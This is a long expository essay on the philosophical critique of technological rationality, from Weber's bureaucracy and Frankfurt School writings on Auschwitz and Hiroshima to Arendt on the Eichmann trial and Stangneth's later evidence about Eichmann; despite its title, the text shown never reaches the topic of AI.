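# Technological rationality and weapons of mass destruction: the critique of modern technology and what it says about advanced AI

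## What the critique claims, and the ideas of Weber it starts from

The critique of technological rationality is a strand of twentieth-century social thought about what modern organisation and technology do to human judgement. Its central claim is that two events of the Second World War were products of modern rational organisation: the murder of about a million people, most of them Jews, at the German camp of Auschwitz, and the American atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Both required planning, specialised labour, applied science and obedient administration, which people in industrial countries otherwise counted among their achievements.

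Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who settled in the United States, rejected the two more usual explanations of Auschwitz. One is that it was barbarism, a collapse of civilisation in a country that had seemed to possess it. The other is the neutrality view of technology, on which a tool has no moral character of its own and does good or harm according to who uses it and for what. A railway can carry grain or prisoners, and whoever sent the prisoners is to blame. The two explanations are compatible, since barbarians can use a neutral tool to do harm. Marcuse denied that totalitarianism was a "relapse into barbarism" and thought that nobody could still maintain that technology was neutral.

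The Oxford political theorist Caroline Ashcroft places Marcuse in a loose group of thinkers in her essay *‘Totalitarian’ Technologies and the Transformation of the Political World*, published on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Like him, Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno, Hannah Arendt, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas were German-Jewish exiles. The French writer Jacques Ellul served in the Resistance. The American Lewis Mumford's only son died fighting the Nazis in Italy. By then Mumford had stopped believing in the moral integrity of the Allied forces, who in his view used the same totalitarian means as their enemy. Martin Heidegger is the exception, a Nazi sympathiser who for a time benefited from the regime. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman applied the group's argument to the Holocaust a generation later. Ashcroft's *Catastrophic Technology* traces the group's scepticism about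 technology to total war, totalitarian rule and nuclear weapons. That history explains why they questioned modern technology. It may also have led them to see the whole of modern life through the worst things in it, so their claims need testing against evidence they did not choose themselves.

Many of the concepts came from Max Weber (1864–1920), a German jurist and economist who became one of the founders of sociology. His heirs also criticized his work. Turner and Factor (1998), in *Weber, Max (1864–1920)*, describe the Frankfurt School, the circle around Horkheimer and Adorno, as critical of it.

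### Weber's theory of rationalisation

Rationalisation is Weber's term for the spread of calculation, written rules and specialised administration through law, economy, state and war. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich late in his life, he illustrated it with a streetcar passenger. The passenger has no idea what makes the car move, whereas a hunter in a tribal society knows far more about his own tools. But the passenger is confident that he could find out if he wished, because no mysterious forces are at work and people can, in the words of Weber (1946), *From Max Weber*, a posthumous English selection, "in principle, master all things by calculation". Weber called this loss of mystery disenchantment. It left people without guidance, since the science that gives them mastery cannot tell them how to live. He took the question of how to live from Tolstoy and thought it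 beyond dispute that science could not answer it.

In practice, rationalization looks fairly ordinary. Double-entry bookkeeping lets an owner calculate profit, a legal code lets a merchant predict how a court will rule, and a factory manager measures what each worker produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) groups such cases under increasing knowledge, impersonality and control, and stresses that Weber denied any universal law of history. He thought different fields of life could become rational in different directions, and that what is rational from one standpoint may be irrational from another.

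Hence his distinction between two kinds of rationality. Formal rationality is how far action is governed by calculation and rule, whatever its goal. Substantive rationality is how far action serves some stated ultimate value. Courts show how the two come apart. A judge who applies the same code to landlord and tenant is formally rational, and businessmen like him because they can calculate what he will do. But Weber observed that formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want courts to make up for their poor chances in life. A court that did so would have to look at the person in front of it and bend the rule. It would become less predictable and, by that value, more just. (The encyclopedia treats this pair as equivalent to another of Weber's, *Zweckrationalität* and *Wertrationalität*. Strictly, those terms sort single actions by what the actor has in mind,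 while formal and substantive rationality are ways of judging a whole procedure.)

Bureaucracy is formal rationality turned into an organisation. Weber's account of it is in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Earlier rulers mostly governed through table companions and court servants, whom they sent on errands with no clear limits. In a modern bureau, each office has a fixed jurisdiction. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal to the higher offices. Officials conduct business through written documents, which are kept in files. They train for the job, work full time, live on a salary and keep the office's money separate from their own. They make decisions according to general rules, which they have had to learn.

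They also decide "without regard for persons". Weber thought a bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more completely it shut out "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements which escape calculation". This protects people from an official's spite, and a man with no connections gets the same permit as the minister's cousin, but it also stops officials from helping anyone out of pity.

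Weber wrote that such an organisation is superior to older ones in the way the machine is superior to handwork. The official is "only a single cog in an ever-moving mechanism", which only the people at the very top can start or stop. It hardly matters who those people are, since Weber thought an occupying enemy need only replace the highest officials and the rest would carry on. He recalled that Bismarck, after his retirement, was surprised to find his ministers managing well without him.

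So far this is close to the neutrality view, and at one point Weber does call bureaucracy a precision instrument that can serve very different interests. But he also thought bureaucracy had power of its own, because officials know more than their masters and guard what they know as official secrets. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his administration ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials who want to obstruct a ruler can therefore do so, which makes the bureaucracy more than his tool.

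Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type, a model that deliberately exaggerates certain features so that an observer can compare real cases with it. Weber said that nobody would find such a model in reality. Evidence that a ministry was muddled and quarrelsome is therefore no objection to Weber, though it may be a serious objection to someone who treats his model as a description of how a particular regime worked.

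Weber traced discipline to the army and defined it as the trained and exact execution of an order, with all personal criticism suspended. His best example is from the English Civil War. The royalist Cavaliers charged with great courage and then scattered to plunder or to take prisoners for ransom, while Cromwell's cavalry trotted forward in close order and kept that order after the attack. Weber concluded that "it was discipline and not gun powder which initiated the transformation" of warfare, and that weapons became fully effective only once soldiers were drilled to use them. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to blame the technology, because in this case the organisation came before the machine.

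Factory managers adopted the army's model of discipline. Under the American system of "scientific management", Weber wrote, they calculate the most profitable use of a worker as they would for any other material, and fit his movements to the rhythm of the machine. Commanders also need enthusiasm in their troops, and they calculate it in much the same way as the yield of a coal deposit. The state owns the soldier's weapons, just as the firm owns the worker's machine, and neither man can do his job outside the organisation.

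In *Politics as a Vocation*, the second of the Munich lectures, Weber said that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction", a view that is uncomfortable to read after 1945. If the civil servant thinks an order is wrong, he should object, but if his superiors insist, he should obey, because otherwise the apparatus would fall to pieces. Personal responsibility belongs to the political leader, who may not pass it on to anyone. Weber asked politicians to follow an ethic of responsibility, which means answering for the foreseeable results of what they do. The arrangement is coherent, and most working democracies have something like it, but it leaves nearly all the moral judgement to the people at the top and is little help if they are criminals.

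Weber's best-known image, the "iron cage", comes from the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). The book traces the methodical habits of modern economic life to Puritans who worked without rest at a calling because they believed God required it. The belief faded but the habits stayed, and later generations lived in an order they had not chosen. Weber called this order a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel, which the American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated as "iron cage" in 1930. The two images differ because a caged animal stays what it was and would leave if someone opened the door, while a casing can be something a creature has grown into, like a shell. Weber's remark in the same passage about specialists without spirit suggests that he feared for what people would become as well as for their freedom. He did not claim to know how it would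 end, and allowed that new prophets might arise or old ideals be reborn.

### A railway office

An invented case shows how these ideas fit together. A clerk in a railway timetable office receives an order from another department for a train of forty closed wagons, from one town to another, on a certain night. The wagons will carry people, whom other men will kill at the destination. The clerk finds a free path by holding back a coal train for two hours. He assigns a locomotive and a crew, works out the charge from the group tariff, arranges for the empty wagons to come back, sends the invoice and files a copy. A colleague could check every step and find no mistake.

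This is excellent as formally rational work, but monstrous when judged by the value of human life. The procedure does not record the difference, because the form has no box for what happens to the load after arrival. The clerk could have used the same skill to send grain to a starving town, and the file would look much the same. If he guesses the truth and delays the train out of pity, he is a bad clerk by the standards of the office. If a colleague takes a bribe to lose the order, then corruption, which the rational office exists to abolish, keeps several thousand people alive for another night.

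Substantive rationality measures an action against some ultimate value, but Weber did not say which. Those who ordered the train may have held the purity of a race to be the highest value, and by that value the train was substantively rational too. An observer can use Weber's terms to say that the act served one value and violated another, but any condemnation has to come from the observer. Horkheimer thought this was what had gone wrong with modern reason, which chose means and no longer judged ends. He called it instrumental reason.

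Weber himself made no claim about genocide or about any weapon like the atomic bomb. He died in 1920, thirteen years before Hitler took power and twenty-five before Hiroshima. Part of his theory also complicates the use later writers made of the rest. Alongside bureaucracy he described charismatic rule, by leaders whose followers believe in their extraordinary gifts, and he saw that such a leader may use discipline, as Napoleon did. A regime can therefore pursue a fanatical purpose through an orderly administration, and anyone explaining its killings still has to show how much came from the administration and how much from the fanaticism.

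### Four claims under one name

People who say that rational organisation produced Auschwitz and Hiroshima may mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim, the *capacity claim*, is that rational organisation makes killing possible on a new scale. It is compatible with the neutrality view, since a powerful tool can still be neutral. The claim is close to a truism for nuclear weapons, because separating uranium or plutonium for a bomb requires a large industrial organisation, but it is a hypothesis that needs testing for genocide. It would gain support if killing slowed when registers, railways or purpose-built installations failed, or if regimes with similar intentions but weaker administrations killed far fewer people. Cases in which lightly organised militias with simple weapons killed as many people as quickly would count against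 it.

The *detachment claim* holds that rational organisation weakens the moral restraint of those who take part, because they see only their own small task, act from far away, or leave the last step to a machine. It would be supported by finding people who refuse to kill by hand but will do a share of the same killing from a desk, with the orders, the cause and the pressure held constant. It would count against the claim if people killed just as readily face to face, or if the officials at the desks knew what they were doing and wanted it. Weber's own text can be used both for and against the claim, because an office that shut out all feeling would shut out hatred along with pity. An administration full of zealous antisemites is therefore not a good example of a Weberian one.

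In his list of the traits of bureaucracy, Weber remarks that an office, "having fulfilled its task", tends to continue in existence. The *momentum claim* is that technical projects likewise continue after their original purpose has lapsed. Testing it requires knowing when the purpose lapsed, whether the project kept receiving money and staff afterwards, and above all whether the new justification came before or after the decision to continue. A project that stopped when its purpose lapsed would count against the claim, as would one that continued because its leaders had openly adopted a different aim. Some projects survive because they are still useful, so survival alone should not be counted as momentum.

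The critique also makes an *essence claim*, that destructiveness belongs to modern technology as such. In Ashcroft's summary of the group's view on the Blog of the APA, destructiveness is "written into" modern technology, and the weapons of the age are total in scope and ambition. If that were right, countries with the same technology but different politics should drift towards the same kind of catastrophe, and attempts to restrain particular technologies should keep failing. Evidence against the claim would include advanced societies that stay free and at peace for long periods, and dangerous techniques that governments have given up and not taken up again. Ashcroft points out that politics has not given way to totalitarianism as these writers expected, and she calls the idea of an inherent tendency to disaster "unfeasibly deterministic". She also asks what dishwashers and tractors have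 in common with vaccines or AI, apart from the word "technology". A defender can always reply that the catastrophe is still coming. That may be true, but someone who gives this reply every time is no longer saying what evidence would change their mind.

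## The Frankfurt School: reason reduced to a tool of domination

The Frankfurt School grew up around the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, whose scholars, most of them Marxists, left Germany when Hitler came to power. In July 1934, Horkheimer accepted Columbia University's offer to house the Institute in New York (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Max Horkheimer*). *Critical theory and the question of technology* (Delanty and Harris, 2021) traces the group's view of technology to both Marx and Weber. The School took its account of rationalisation from Weber and learned from Marx to ask who gained by it. During the 1940s its members combined these into an argument that modern reason had itself become a means of ruling people.

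### Marcuse: judgement becomes adjustment

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, began with the individual imagined by thinkers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who could work out for himself how to live and accepted only standards he had examined with his own reason. Because society was not yet rational, this individual inevitably came into conflict with it. Marcuse thought this ideal had depended on a market of small competitors, where a man could point to his goods as his own achievement. Mechanisation favoured the firms with the most equipment. Independent producers could not compete and went to work for large enterprises, where other people decided what they did and how their success was measured.

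He called the habit of mind that people learned there technological rationality. People who think this way judge what is reasonable by its efficiency within the existing apparatus, by which he meant industry's machines and the organisations that run them. An efficient worker still makes choices, but only among means to "a goal which he did not set".

Marcuse's own example is a man on a long drive who picks his route from a highway map. Towns, lakes and mountains become obstacles to go around. Signs direct him and even show him where to admire the view, and someone has built a parking space at the best spot. All of it is for his benefit, and he gets what he wants. If he insisted on finding his own way, he would lose time and look like a crank. Marcuse worried because the driver complies without being forced. He does it because it is sensible, and after enough practice he stops distinguishing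 what is sensible from what the system requires.

Opposition movements changed in the same way. Trade unions and workers' parties could oppose large firms only by becoming large organisations themselves, with their own officials and a stake in the existing order. Their ideas lost critical force as they became familiar, and fascists could then borrow anti-capitalist slogans and direct them against "Jewish capitalism".

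Marcuse called the Third Reich a form of "technocracy". He meant that the technical needs of conquest had replaced both profit and the general welfare as the test of policy, not that engineers governed Germany. The regime used brute force, which he described as foreign to technology, but it also relied on propaganda, faster work, the training of young people and the merging of company, party and state bureaucracies. In his account, its subjects had become isolated people looking after themselves, and their anger was easy to turn against weaker competitors and outsiders, including Jews, foreigners and national minorities.

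Marcuse still thought that technology could free people. He used "technics" for the machinery of industry, transport and communication, and "technology" for the whole social process that includes it. Technics, he argued, could serve liberty as well as tyranny. Almost anyone can learn standardised work, so the gap between managers and the people they managed came to depend more on power and less on talent, and a democratic society could close it. Mass production could also cut the hours that people spend on necessities. He rejected calls to return to the simple life, whose advocates, he wrote, "readily join forces with a terroristic technocracy".

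He also predicted that fascism would have to hold back production to keep control, and would fall to a more efficient power. Germany did lose to enemies who produced more, but they also had more people and raw materials, so its defeat is weak evidence for his prediction. The essay as a whole is an early form of the detachment claim and is incompatible with the essence claim.

### Horkheimer: reason without ends

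Horkheimer's *The End of Reason*, published in the same volume of the Institute's journal, approached the problem through the history of philosophy. Reason was once supposed to order relations among people and justify society's demands on them. Freedom, justice and truth drew their authority from it. But reason also meant criticism, and generations of sceptics used it to reject one idea after another as superstition, until all that remained of it was "the optimum adaptation of means to ends". Horkheimer wrote that when dictators appealed to reason, they meant that "they possess the most tanks", that they had been rational enough to build them, and that others should be rational enough to give in.

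In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) later named the two conceptions. On the older one, objective reason, reason can discover truths and norms that bind everyone. Subjective reason only coordinates means with whatever ends a person happens to have. Someone who believes in objective reason can call a law permitting slavery irrational, while someone with only subjective reason can say only that slavery is inefficient or that he dislikes it. On this second view, preferring justice to injustice has no more rational standing than preferring red to blue. Horkheimer compared subjective reason to a razor blade sharpened so many times that it becomes too thin to do even its own narrow job.

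In the 1941 essay, Horkheimer explains mainly through economics how this led to fascism. When many small firms competed, they needed agreements with one another, and all of them benefited from some standard of decent conduct. Monopolies had no such need. Horkheimer compared them to the protection rackets of big cities, which first share out the territory and then fight to unify it. He thought the German economy had itself led to gangster rule, rather than a gang breaking into the state from outside. The rise of monopolies also damaged the individual. A man with secure property could plan for his old age and his heirs, which gave him a continuous self to preserve, whereas an employee of a monopoly needed only quick reactions and a willingness to go along.

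Horkheimer thought that such people hated anyone who would not adjust. He attributed the hatred of Jews and the wish to kill the insane to suspicion of people who held to a faith even though it served no practical purpose. Their existence suggested that adjustment might not be the only way to live. This is an interesting guess, but the only evidence he offered was his impression of Nazi conduct. He still believed people could use reason to name injustice, and he ended by saying that the only choices left were "barbarism or freedom".

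### *Dialectic of Enlightenment*: Odysseus and the antisemite

In 1941 Horkheimer moved to the Los Angeles area, where he worked with Theodor Adorno, a philosopher and music critic. Their *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, begun as early as 1942, moved the origin of the trouble back by almost three thousand years. By enlightenment they meant the advance of thought in general, of which the eighteenth-century movement was only one stage. Early in the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they describe the result in a famous sentence: "the wholly enlightened earth is radiant with triumphant calamity".

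Their account begins with people who feared nature, were at its mercy and wanted to control it. Magicians tried to do so by imitating spirits, and priests by making sacrifices, in which an animal died in place of a person. The particular animal still mattered. Science completed the substitution by treating a laboratory rabbit as a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. To control things in general, a thinker has to ignore whatever makes each of them different, and he ends up knowing them as a dictator knows his subjects, "to the extent that he can manipulate them". People are then treated the same way, as units of labour or entries in statistics. The thinker also does this to himself, because the steady, calculating self that masters nature has to suppress its own impulses. Finally, a science that accepts only facts presents the existing order as something nobody can alter, and so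 returns to the fatalism of the myths it set out to destroy.

Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate their argument with the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose song is so beautiful that sailors who hear it steer towards it and die. Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen but not follow. Everyone survives. The rowers know only that the song is dangerous. Odysseus hears it but can do nothing about it, and when he signals for release they tighten the ropes. Horkheimer and Adorno see the ship as a small model of class society, in which mastering a natural danger requires a commander to control other men and do violence to himself. The pleasure left to him is like that of a concert audience sitting still in its seats.

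The episode is a very good allegory but almost no evidence, since another reader could take it as a story about a sensible precaution. If the crew had voted to plug their ears with wax and drawn lots for who would be tied to the mast, they would have escaped the danger just as well without anyone in command. The episode therefore shows that control of nature can go together with command over people, but not whether it has to.

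The chapter on antisemitism, part of which Horkheimer and Adorno wrote with their colleague Leo Löwenthal, adds a motive for killing, which their story of reason lacks. The motive is partly economic. Workers lose by the wage contract, but they feel the loss in the shop, where their money runs out, so they blame the merchant instead of the manufacturer. European societies had long confined many Jews to trade, which made them easy to blame. The motive is also psychological. The antisemite has wishes he cannot admit to, such as a wish for unlimited power, so he attributes them to Jews and attacks in what he takes to be self-defence. Horkheimer and Adorno called this false projection. In a section added for the 1947 edition, they argued that antisemitism had become one item on a party "ticket", which supporters accept whole whether or not they have ever met a Jew.

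These ideas are hard to reconcile, because false projection describes a man who is obsessed and the ticket describes one who hardly cares. Both types surely existed in Germany, and a theory of industrial killing would need to identify what each type did.

### What the authors knew of the camps

Marcuse and Horkheimer wrote their 1941 essays before news of the extermination camps reached the United States. In Horkheimer's essay, people sometimes come back from the camps, repeating the jargon of their jailers. Both men had in mind factories, monopolies and the police terror of the 1930s, not Auschwitz, and later readers extended their arguments to the gas chambers. Horkheimer and Adorno, however, finished the first version of their book in 1944, more than a year after the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews.

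Marcuse's case is the best documented, because he went to work for the American government. Müller traces his wartime papers in *Bearing Witness to the Liquidation of Western Dasein*. In June 1942 Marcuse described a German mentality with two layers, one matter-of-fact and efficient, the other full of myths about blood and race. The regime used these myths as instruments, but could do so only because people were already attached to them. This account of the "rationalization of the irrational" improves considerably on his 1941 essay, which had relied almost entirely on efficiency as an explanation.

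From March 1943 Marcuse was an analyst at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. His friend and superior there, Franz Neumann, held a "spearhead theory", according to which the Nazis persecuted Jews as a means of destroying free institutions in general. An obvious weakness of the theory is that a regime which needs an enemy to hold its population together has a reason to keep some of that enemy alive. In July 1943 Marcuse wrote to Horkheimer that the theory now seemed inadequate. Nazi propaganda had begun to treat the Jew as something that also existed inside Gentiles, so the regime would still have an enemy after annihilating actual Jews.

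Marcuse's official papers were cruder than his letters. A file of January 1945, which the historian Barry Katz attributed to Marcuse and Neumann, mentioned gas chambers and crematories and noted that the men who used them had also built the regime's orderly police administration. In June 1945 Marcuse was still listing the uses of antisemitism: Jews were a weak target, a common enemy for groups that otherwise disagreed, and competitors whose removal would profit small businessmen. Two years later he wrote to his old teacher Heidegger that the regime had killed millions of Jews "merely because they were Jews", which hardly explains the killing by its uses.

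Historians have found the group's relative silence puzzling. Müller reports several explanations, including a Marxist loyalty to the German working class and the limited mandate of the intelligence service. He himself attributes the silence to knowledge and despair, and perhaps to trauma, since some of Marcuse's relatives died in the Theresienstadt ghetto. He may be right about Marcuse, but ignorance would explain the silence equally well. The passage he relies on most, in which Marcuse wrote in 1942 that the terror exceeded the powers of art, does not mention Jews.

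### The bomb

The atomic bomb came later and never received a full treatment from the group. Marcuse returned to it in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), which opens by asking whether the threat of atomic catastrophe also protects the forces that keep the danger going. He argued that it does, because the threat justifies defence production, which gives people work and a comfortable life, and they then see no reason to oppose the system that provides it. He collected phrases such as "clean bomb" and "harmless fall-out", in which the adjective hides the horror of the noun. The engineer, the union and the voter each act rationally by their own standards, but together they prepare a catastrophe that would kill them all.

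This is close to the momentum claim that technical projects carry on after their purpose has lapsed, but Marcuse thought the weapons had acquired a further purpose at home, keeping the population content. A simpler rival explanation is that each government kept its bombs because the other had them. Marcuse did not check whether the size of arsenals followed the adversary's forces or domestic employment, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

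In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno denied that any universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but said that one does lead "from the slingshot to the megaton bomb". The only continuity he could find in history was control, first over nature, then over people and finally over their inner lives. Weapons have become more powerful, but that is just the capacity claim, which nobody disputes. One could draw an equally continuous line from herbal remedies to the smallpox vaccine. Adorno would presumably have answered that a single megaton bomb can undo the good done by a great many vaccines. That is a good reason to worry about the bomb, but a much weaker reason to treat the development of weapons as the main course of history.

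### The argument, step by step

Put together, and with the differences between the authors smoothed over, the case runs as follows.

1. Modern people treat reason as a way of choosing means, and treat ends as matters of preference.
2. People who reason in this way lose the ability to judge the organisations they serve, and adjust to them instead.
3. The effort to master nature, which made such reasoning valuable, extends to the mastery of people.
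4. A society in this condition has no rational ground for refusing to destroy people once its rulers find that useful.

Therefore the death camps and the bomb are what one should expect from modern reason, and not departures from it.

The claim that ends have become preferences fairly describes some philosophers, notably the logical positivists, who held that statements about value do not state facts. Horkheimer repeatedly blamed them. But positivists such as Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath were socialists who ended up in exile, while Heidegger, who rejected their kind of philosophy, joined the Nazi party. A person can doubt that murder can be proved wrong and still refuse to take part in it. Horkheimer could reply that private decency is not enough, and that a culture unable to give reasons for its values will lose the argument when dictators arrive. If so, we would expect Germans who believed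 in an objective moral law to have resisted more than others did. A few resisted very bravely, but most churchgoers went along with the Nazis.

The claim about lost judgement is hard to reconcile with Marcuse's own essay. Late in it he wrote that in the face of fascist barbarism "everyone knows what freedom means". If so, the apparatus has not absorbed everyone's reason. Müller records that in November 1944 Marcuse drew up criteria by which the occupying army could identify real opponents of the regime, so he evidently expected there to be some. The criteria included having criticised the regime in public or helped its victims. How the apparatus affects ordinary participants' judgement is a psychological question, and none of these writers had experiments on it at the time.

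It is doubtful that mastery of nature turns into mastery of people, since slave-owners and conquerors dominated others with very little control over nature. *The Concept of Enlightenment* also suggests the opposite causal story, in which abstract thought rests on the distance from things that a ruler gains by having others handle them. On that account, the domination of people comes first and shapes how they think about nature, so less domination might produce a different kind of science. The two processes may reinforce each other, but then neither is the root cause, and the historical path from Homer to Hitler looks less inevitable.

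The last premise is correct as far as logic goes, because reason that only finds means cannot condemn an end. But it cannot recommend one either, and having no objection to murder does not make anyone want to commit it. That desire has to come from somewhere else, which is presumably why Marcuse turned to myth in 1942 and Horkheimer and Adorno turned to projection. Their explanations then rested mostly on hatred, with instrumental reason as the condition that lets people act on it.

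The conclusion is therefore too strong for its premises. They support the view that a society skilled in means and careless about ends is capable of terrible things, but not that it will probably do them. Horkheimer and Adorno say in their preface that they drew on social phenomena in America in the 1930s and 1940s. America built the atomic bomb, which supports their argument, but it had the mass culture and conformity they described and built no death camps, which counts against it.

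### Habermas and Feenberg

Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant and the leading figure of the School's next generation, objected in the 1980s that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermines its own argument. If reason is disguised domination, then so is the book's argument against reason, and readers have no grounds to accept it. He called this a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of arguing presupposes what the argument denies.

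Defenders answer that Horkheimer and Adorno never condemned all reason. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) cites their stated aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment". Adorno likewise wanted reason to examine rationality as one part of a larger whole, without worshipping or rejecting it. This fairly describes their intentions, but they also wrote that "Enlightenment is totalitarian", which makes it hard to see what kind of reason is left to do the examining. They acknowledged the difficulty in the preface, where they said they had no doubt that freedom depends on enlightened thought and admitted that this begged the question. Habermas's point therefore holds in a milder form, because they had a standard but did not say where it came from.

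In a 1968 essay, Habermas distinguished purposive action, which aims at technical success, from communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding about what is true or right. Technology belongs to the first kind. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs, but people can settle whether to build one only by giving each other reasons. On this view, technical reason is legitimate in its own place, and the problem arises when governments treat political questions as technical ones and hand them to experts. Habermas therefore dismissed Marcuse's later hope for a new science and technology that would not dominate nature, because he thought controlling things is what technology does.

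The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse, thought that Habermas had conceded too much. Delanty and Harris report that Feenberg showed Habermas's view makes technology essentially neutral. They add that the view is contradictory, because it places technology outside social life and then counts it as a source of domination within it. Feenberg argued instead that engineers nearly always have several workable designs, and that their choice depends partly on whose interests count. In one of his examples, exploding steamboat boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, and owners resisted the cost of safer boilers until Congress imposed effective standards in 1852. Thicker walls and a safety valve then became part of what defined a proper boiler, so the design itself reflected a political decision.

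This answers the fatalism in the Frankfurt account well for boilers, but less well for weapons. Designers can put a lock on a nuclear warhead so that a rogue officer cannot fire it. That is an important safeguard, but the warhead's purpose is still destruction. No design change could have made a gas chamber acceptable. When a technology is meant to destroy, the political choice that matters is whether to build it at all, and here Habermas's distinction is more useful than Feenberg's.

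### Capitalism or technology?

Readers still disagree about what Marcuse blamed. In 1941 he blamed the economic order, writing that technics hold people back "only insofar as they are tied to a social apparatus which perpetuates scarcity". By 1964 he had dropped the idea that technology was neutral, and wrote that domination "operates already in the concept and construction of techniques". The editors who later reprinted the 1941 essay treated its view of technique as neutral as an anomaly in his work. Delanty and Harris see more continuity. In their reading, he always criticized the use of technology for domination without regard to desirable goals, and he rarely discussed particular machines other than cars, televisions and the assembly line.

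The choice affects the remedy. If private ownership is to blame, a society could take over the factories and keep the machines. If the machines themselves embody domination, new owners will end up running the same kind of society and will need different machines. The Soviet Union is close to a test of this. It abolished private ownership of industry, enthusiastically adopted American methods of scientific management and exploded its own atomic bomb in 1949. Marcuse studied the country in the 1950s and found much the same discipline and devotion to output as under capitalism. This is evidence against blaming capitalism alone. A Marxist can answer that the Soviet state behaved like one enormous capitalist, but then "capitalism" means little more than large-scale industry run from above, and the two explanations barely differ.

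## Arendt and Anders: doing what one cannot think through or imagine

The Frankfurt School explained mass destruction through monopoly, class and the history of reason, and had much less to say about the individual who signs a transport order or flies a bomber. Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders began with that individual and asked how people who are not especially wicked come to take part in mass killing. Arendt answered that they do not stop to think about what they are doing, while Anders answered that they cannot imagine it, and that hardly anyone could.

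*Thought after Auschwitz and Hiroshima* (Liessmann, 2011) recounts how Arendt and Anders met in 1925 in Edmund Husserl's discussion group in Freiburg, married a few years later, fled to Paris in 1933 and then divorced. Arendt made her name in New York with a study of totalitarian rule. Anders, whose real name was Günther Stern, had a harder exile. Adorno's resistance had already helped to end his hopes of a university post in Frankfurt, and in America he took factory jobs and cleaned props rooms in Hollywood. He moved to Vienna in 1950 and wrote about the bomb for most of the rest of his life.

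### Rule by nobody

Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody". The clerk who refuses a permit is applying a directive, the man who drafted the directive relied on a report, and the man who wrote the report only collected figures. Arendt thought this could be the most tyrannical kind of rule because nobody can be held responsible, whereas a subject with a grievance against a king knows whom to blame. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she found an early form of it in the British administration of Egypt, where officials governed a foreign population by decree and preferred to stay out of sight.

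Weber still held the political leader at the top of the hierarchy responsible. Arendt's phrase leaves not even the leader responsible, so it does not fit a country ruled by Hitler well. It better describes how the regime looked from below. In Liessmann's summary of her book, totalitarian movements drew people into many associations and often gave them a small post to run, until the line between rulers and ruled blurred and anyone who merely stayed out became an enemy. Millions of people held a little authority, but few of them can have felt that they had decided anything.

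Arendt never treated this as an excuse. Judges cannot try a system, so they treat the defendant as a man rather than a cog and ask what he did. If he answers that anyone else in his post would have done the same, she compares him to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit that day's offences.

### The trial of Adolf Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann was an SS lieutenant colonel. Garcia (2024) recounts in *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann* that he took part in the 1942 Wannsee conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, and then took charge of transporting them to the extermination camps. After the war he lived in Argentina as Ricardo Klement until Israeli agents seized him in 1960. Arendt reported on his trial for the *New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She spent only some weeks in Jerusalem and relied heavily on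 transcripts, so Liessmann is too generous in saying that she followed every detail of the proceedings.

Arendt was struck most by how Eichmann talked. He apologised to the court that officialese was his only language. He explained to the Israeli policeman who questioned him, a German Jew, why he had never been promoted beyond lieutenant colonel, and he seemed to expect sympathy. He also described a meeting at Auschwitz with Berthold Storfer, a Jewish official he had dealt with in Vienna who was now a prisoner there. Eichmann told Storfer that he could not get him out, but arranged for him to sweep the gravel paths instead of doing heavy labour. Storfer was dead six weeks later, yet Eichmann remembered the meeting as a pleasant human encounter.

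Arendt called Eichmann thoughtless, meaning that he could not look at anything from another person's point of view and that his stock phrases protected him from noticing. She did not think he was stupid, since he had organised a very complicated operation. The "banality of evil" in her subtitle describes the man, not his deeds, which were monstrous. The only motive she could find in him was an unusual eagerness to advance his career. She also rejected the popular reading that there is an Eichmann in every one of us.

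Arendt thought Eichmann did have a conscience, but that he took its contents from the people around him. At Wannsee he watched senior civil servants, his social superiors, compete to help, and he said he had felt free of guilt, like Pontius Pilate. He even claimed to have lived by Kant's moral law. Arendt replied that he had replaced Kant's universal law with the will of Hitler. This helped her explain why Eichmann disapproved and tried to carry on when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, began to wind down the killing in the autumn of 1944 in the hope of bargaining with the Allies. Others put this down to hatred, but she thought he was being loyal to what he took to be the law.

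Arendt thought the court was right to hang Eichmann, because in politics an adult who obeys is giving his support. But she criticised the judges for misunderstanding the crime. In the passages Liessmann quotes, she argues that legal discrimination and mass expulsion had many precedents, whereas the attempt to remove a whole people from the earth was an attack on human diversity. She therefore saw it as a crime against mankind, committed on the body of the Jewish people.

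### What Eichmann said in Argentina

The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth did the most to discredit this portrait. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, in English 2014) she pieced together the papers of his years in hiding from several archives, including his own manuscripts and long transcripts of conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, and a circle of sympathisers in Buenos Aires. In these papers Eichmann disputes the early histories of the Holocaust, which he had read. He calls himself a cautious bureaucrat who was also a "fanatical warrior" for the freedom of his blood. He says he would have been satisfied if Germany had killed all 10.3 million Jews in its statistics. Stangneth concluded that Eichmann had prepared the role of a colourless official for his judges in Jerusalem.

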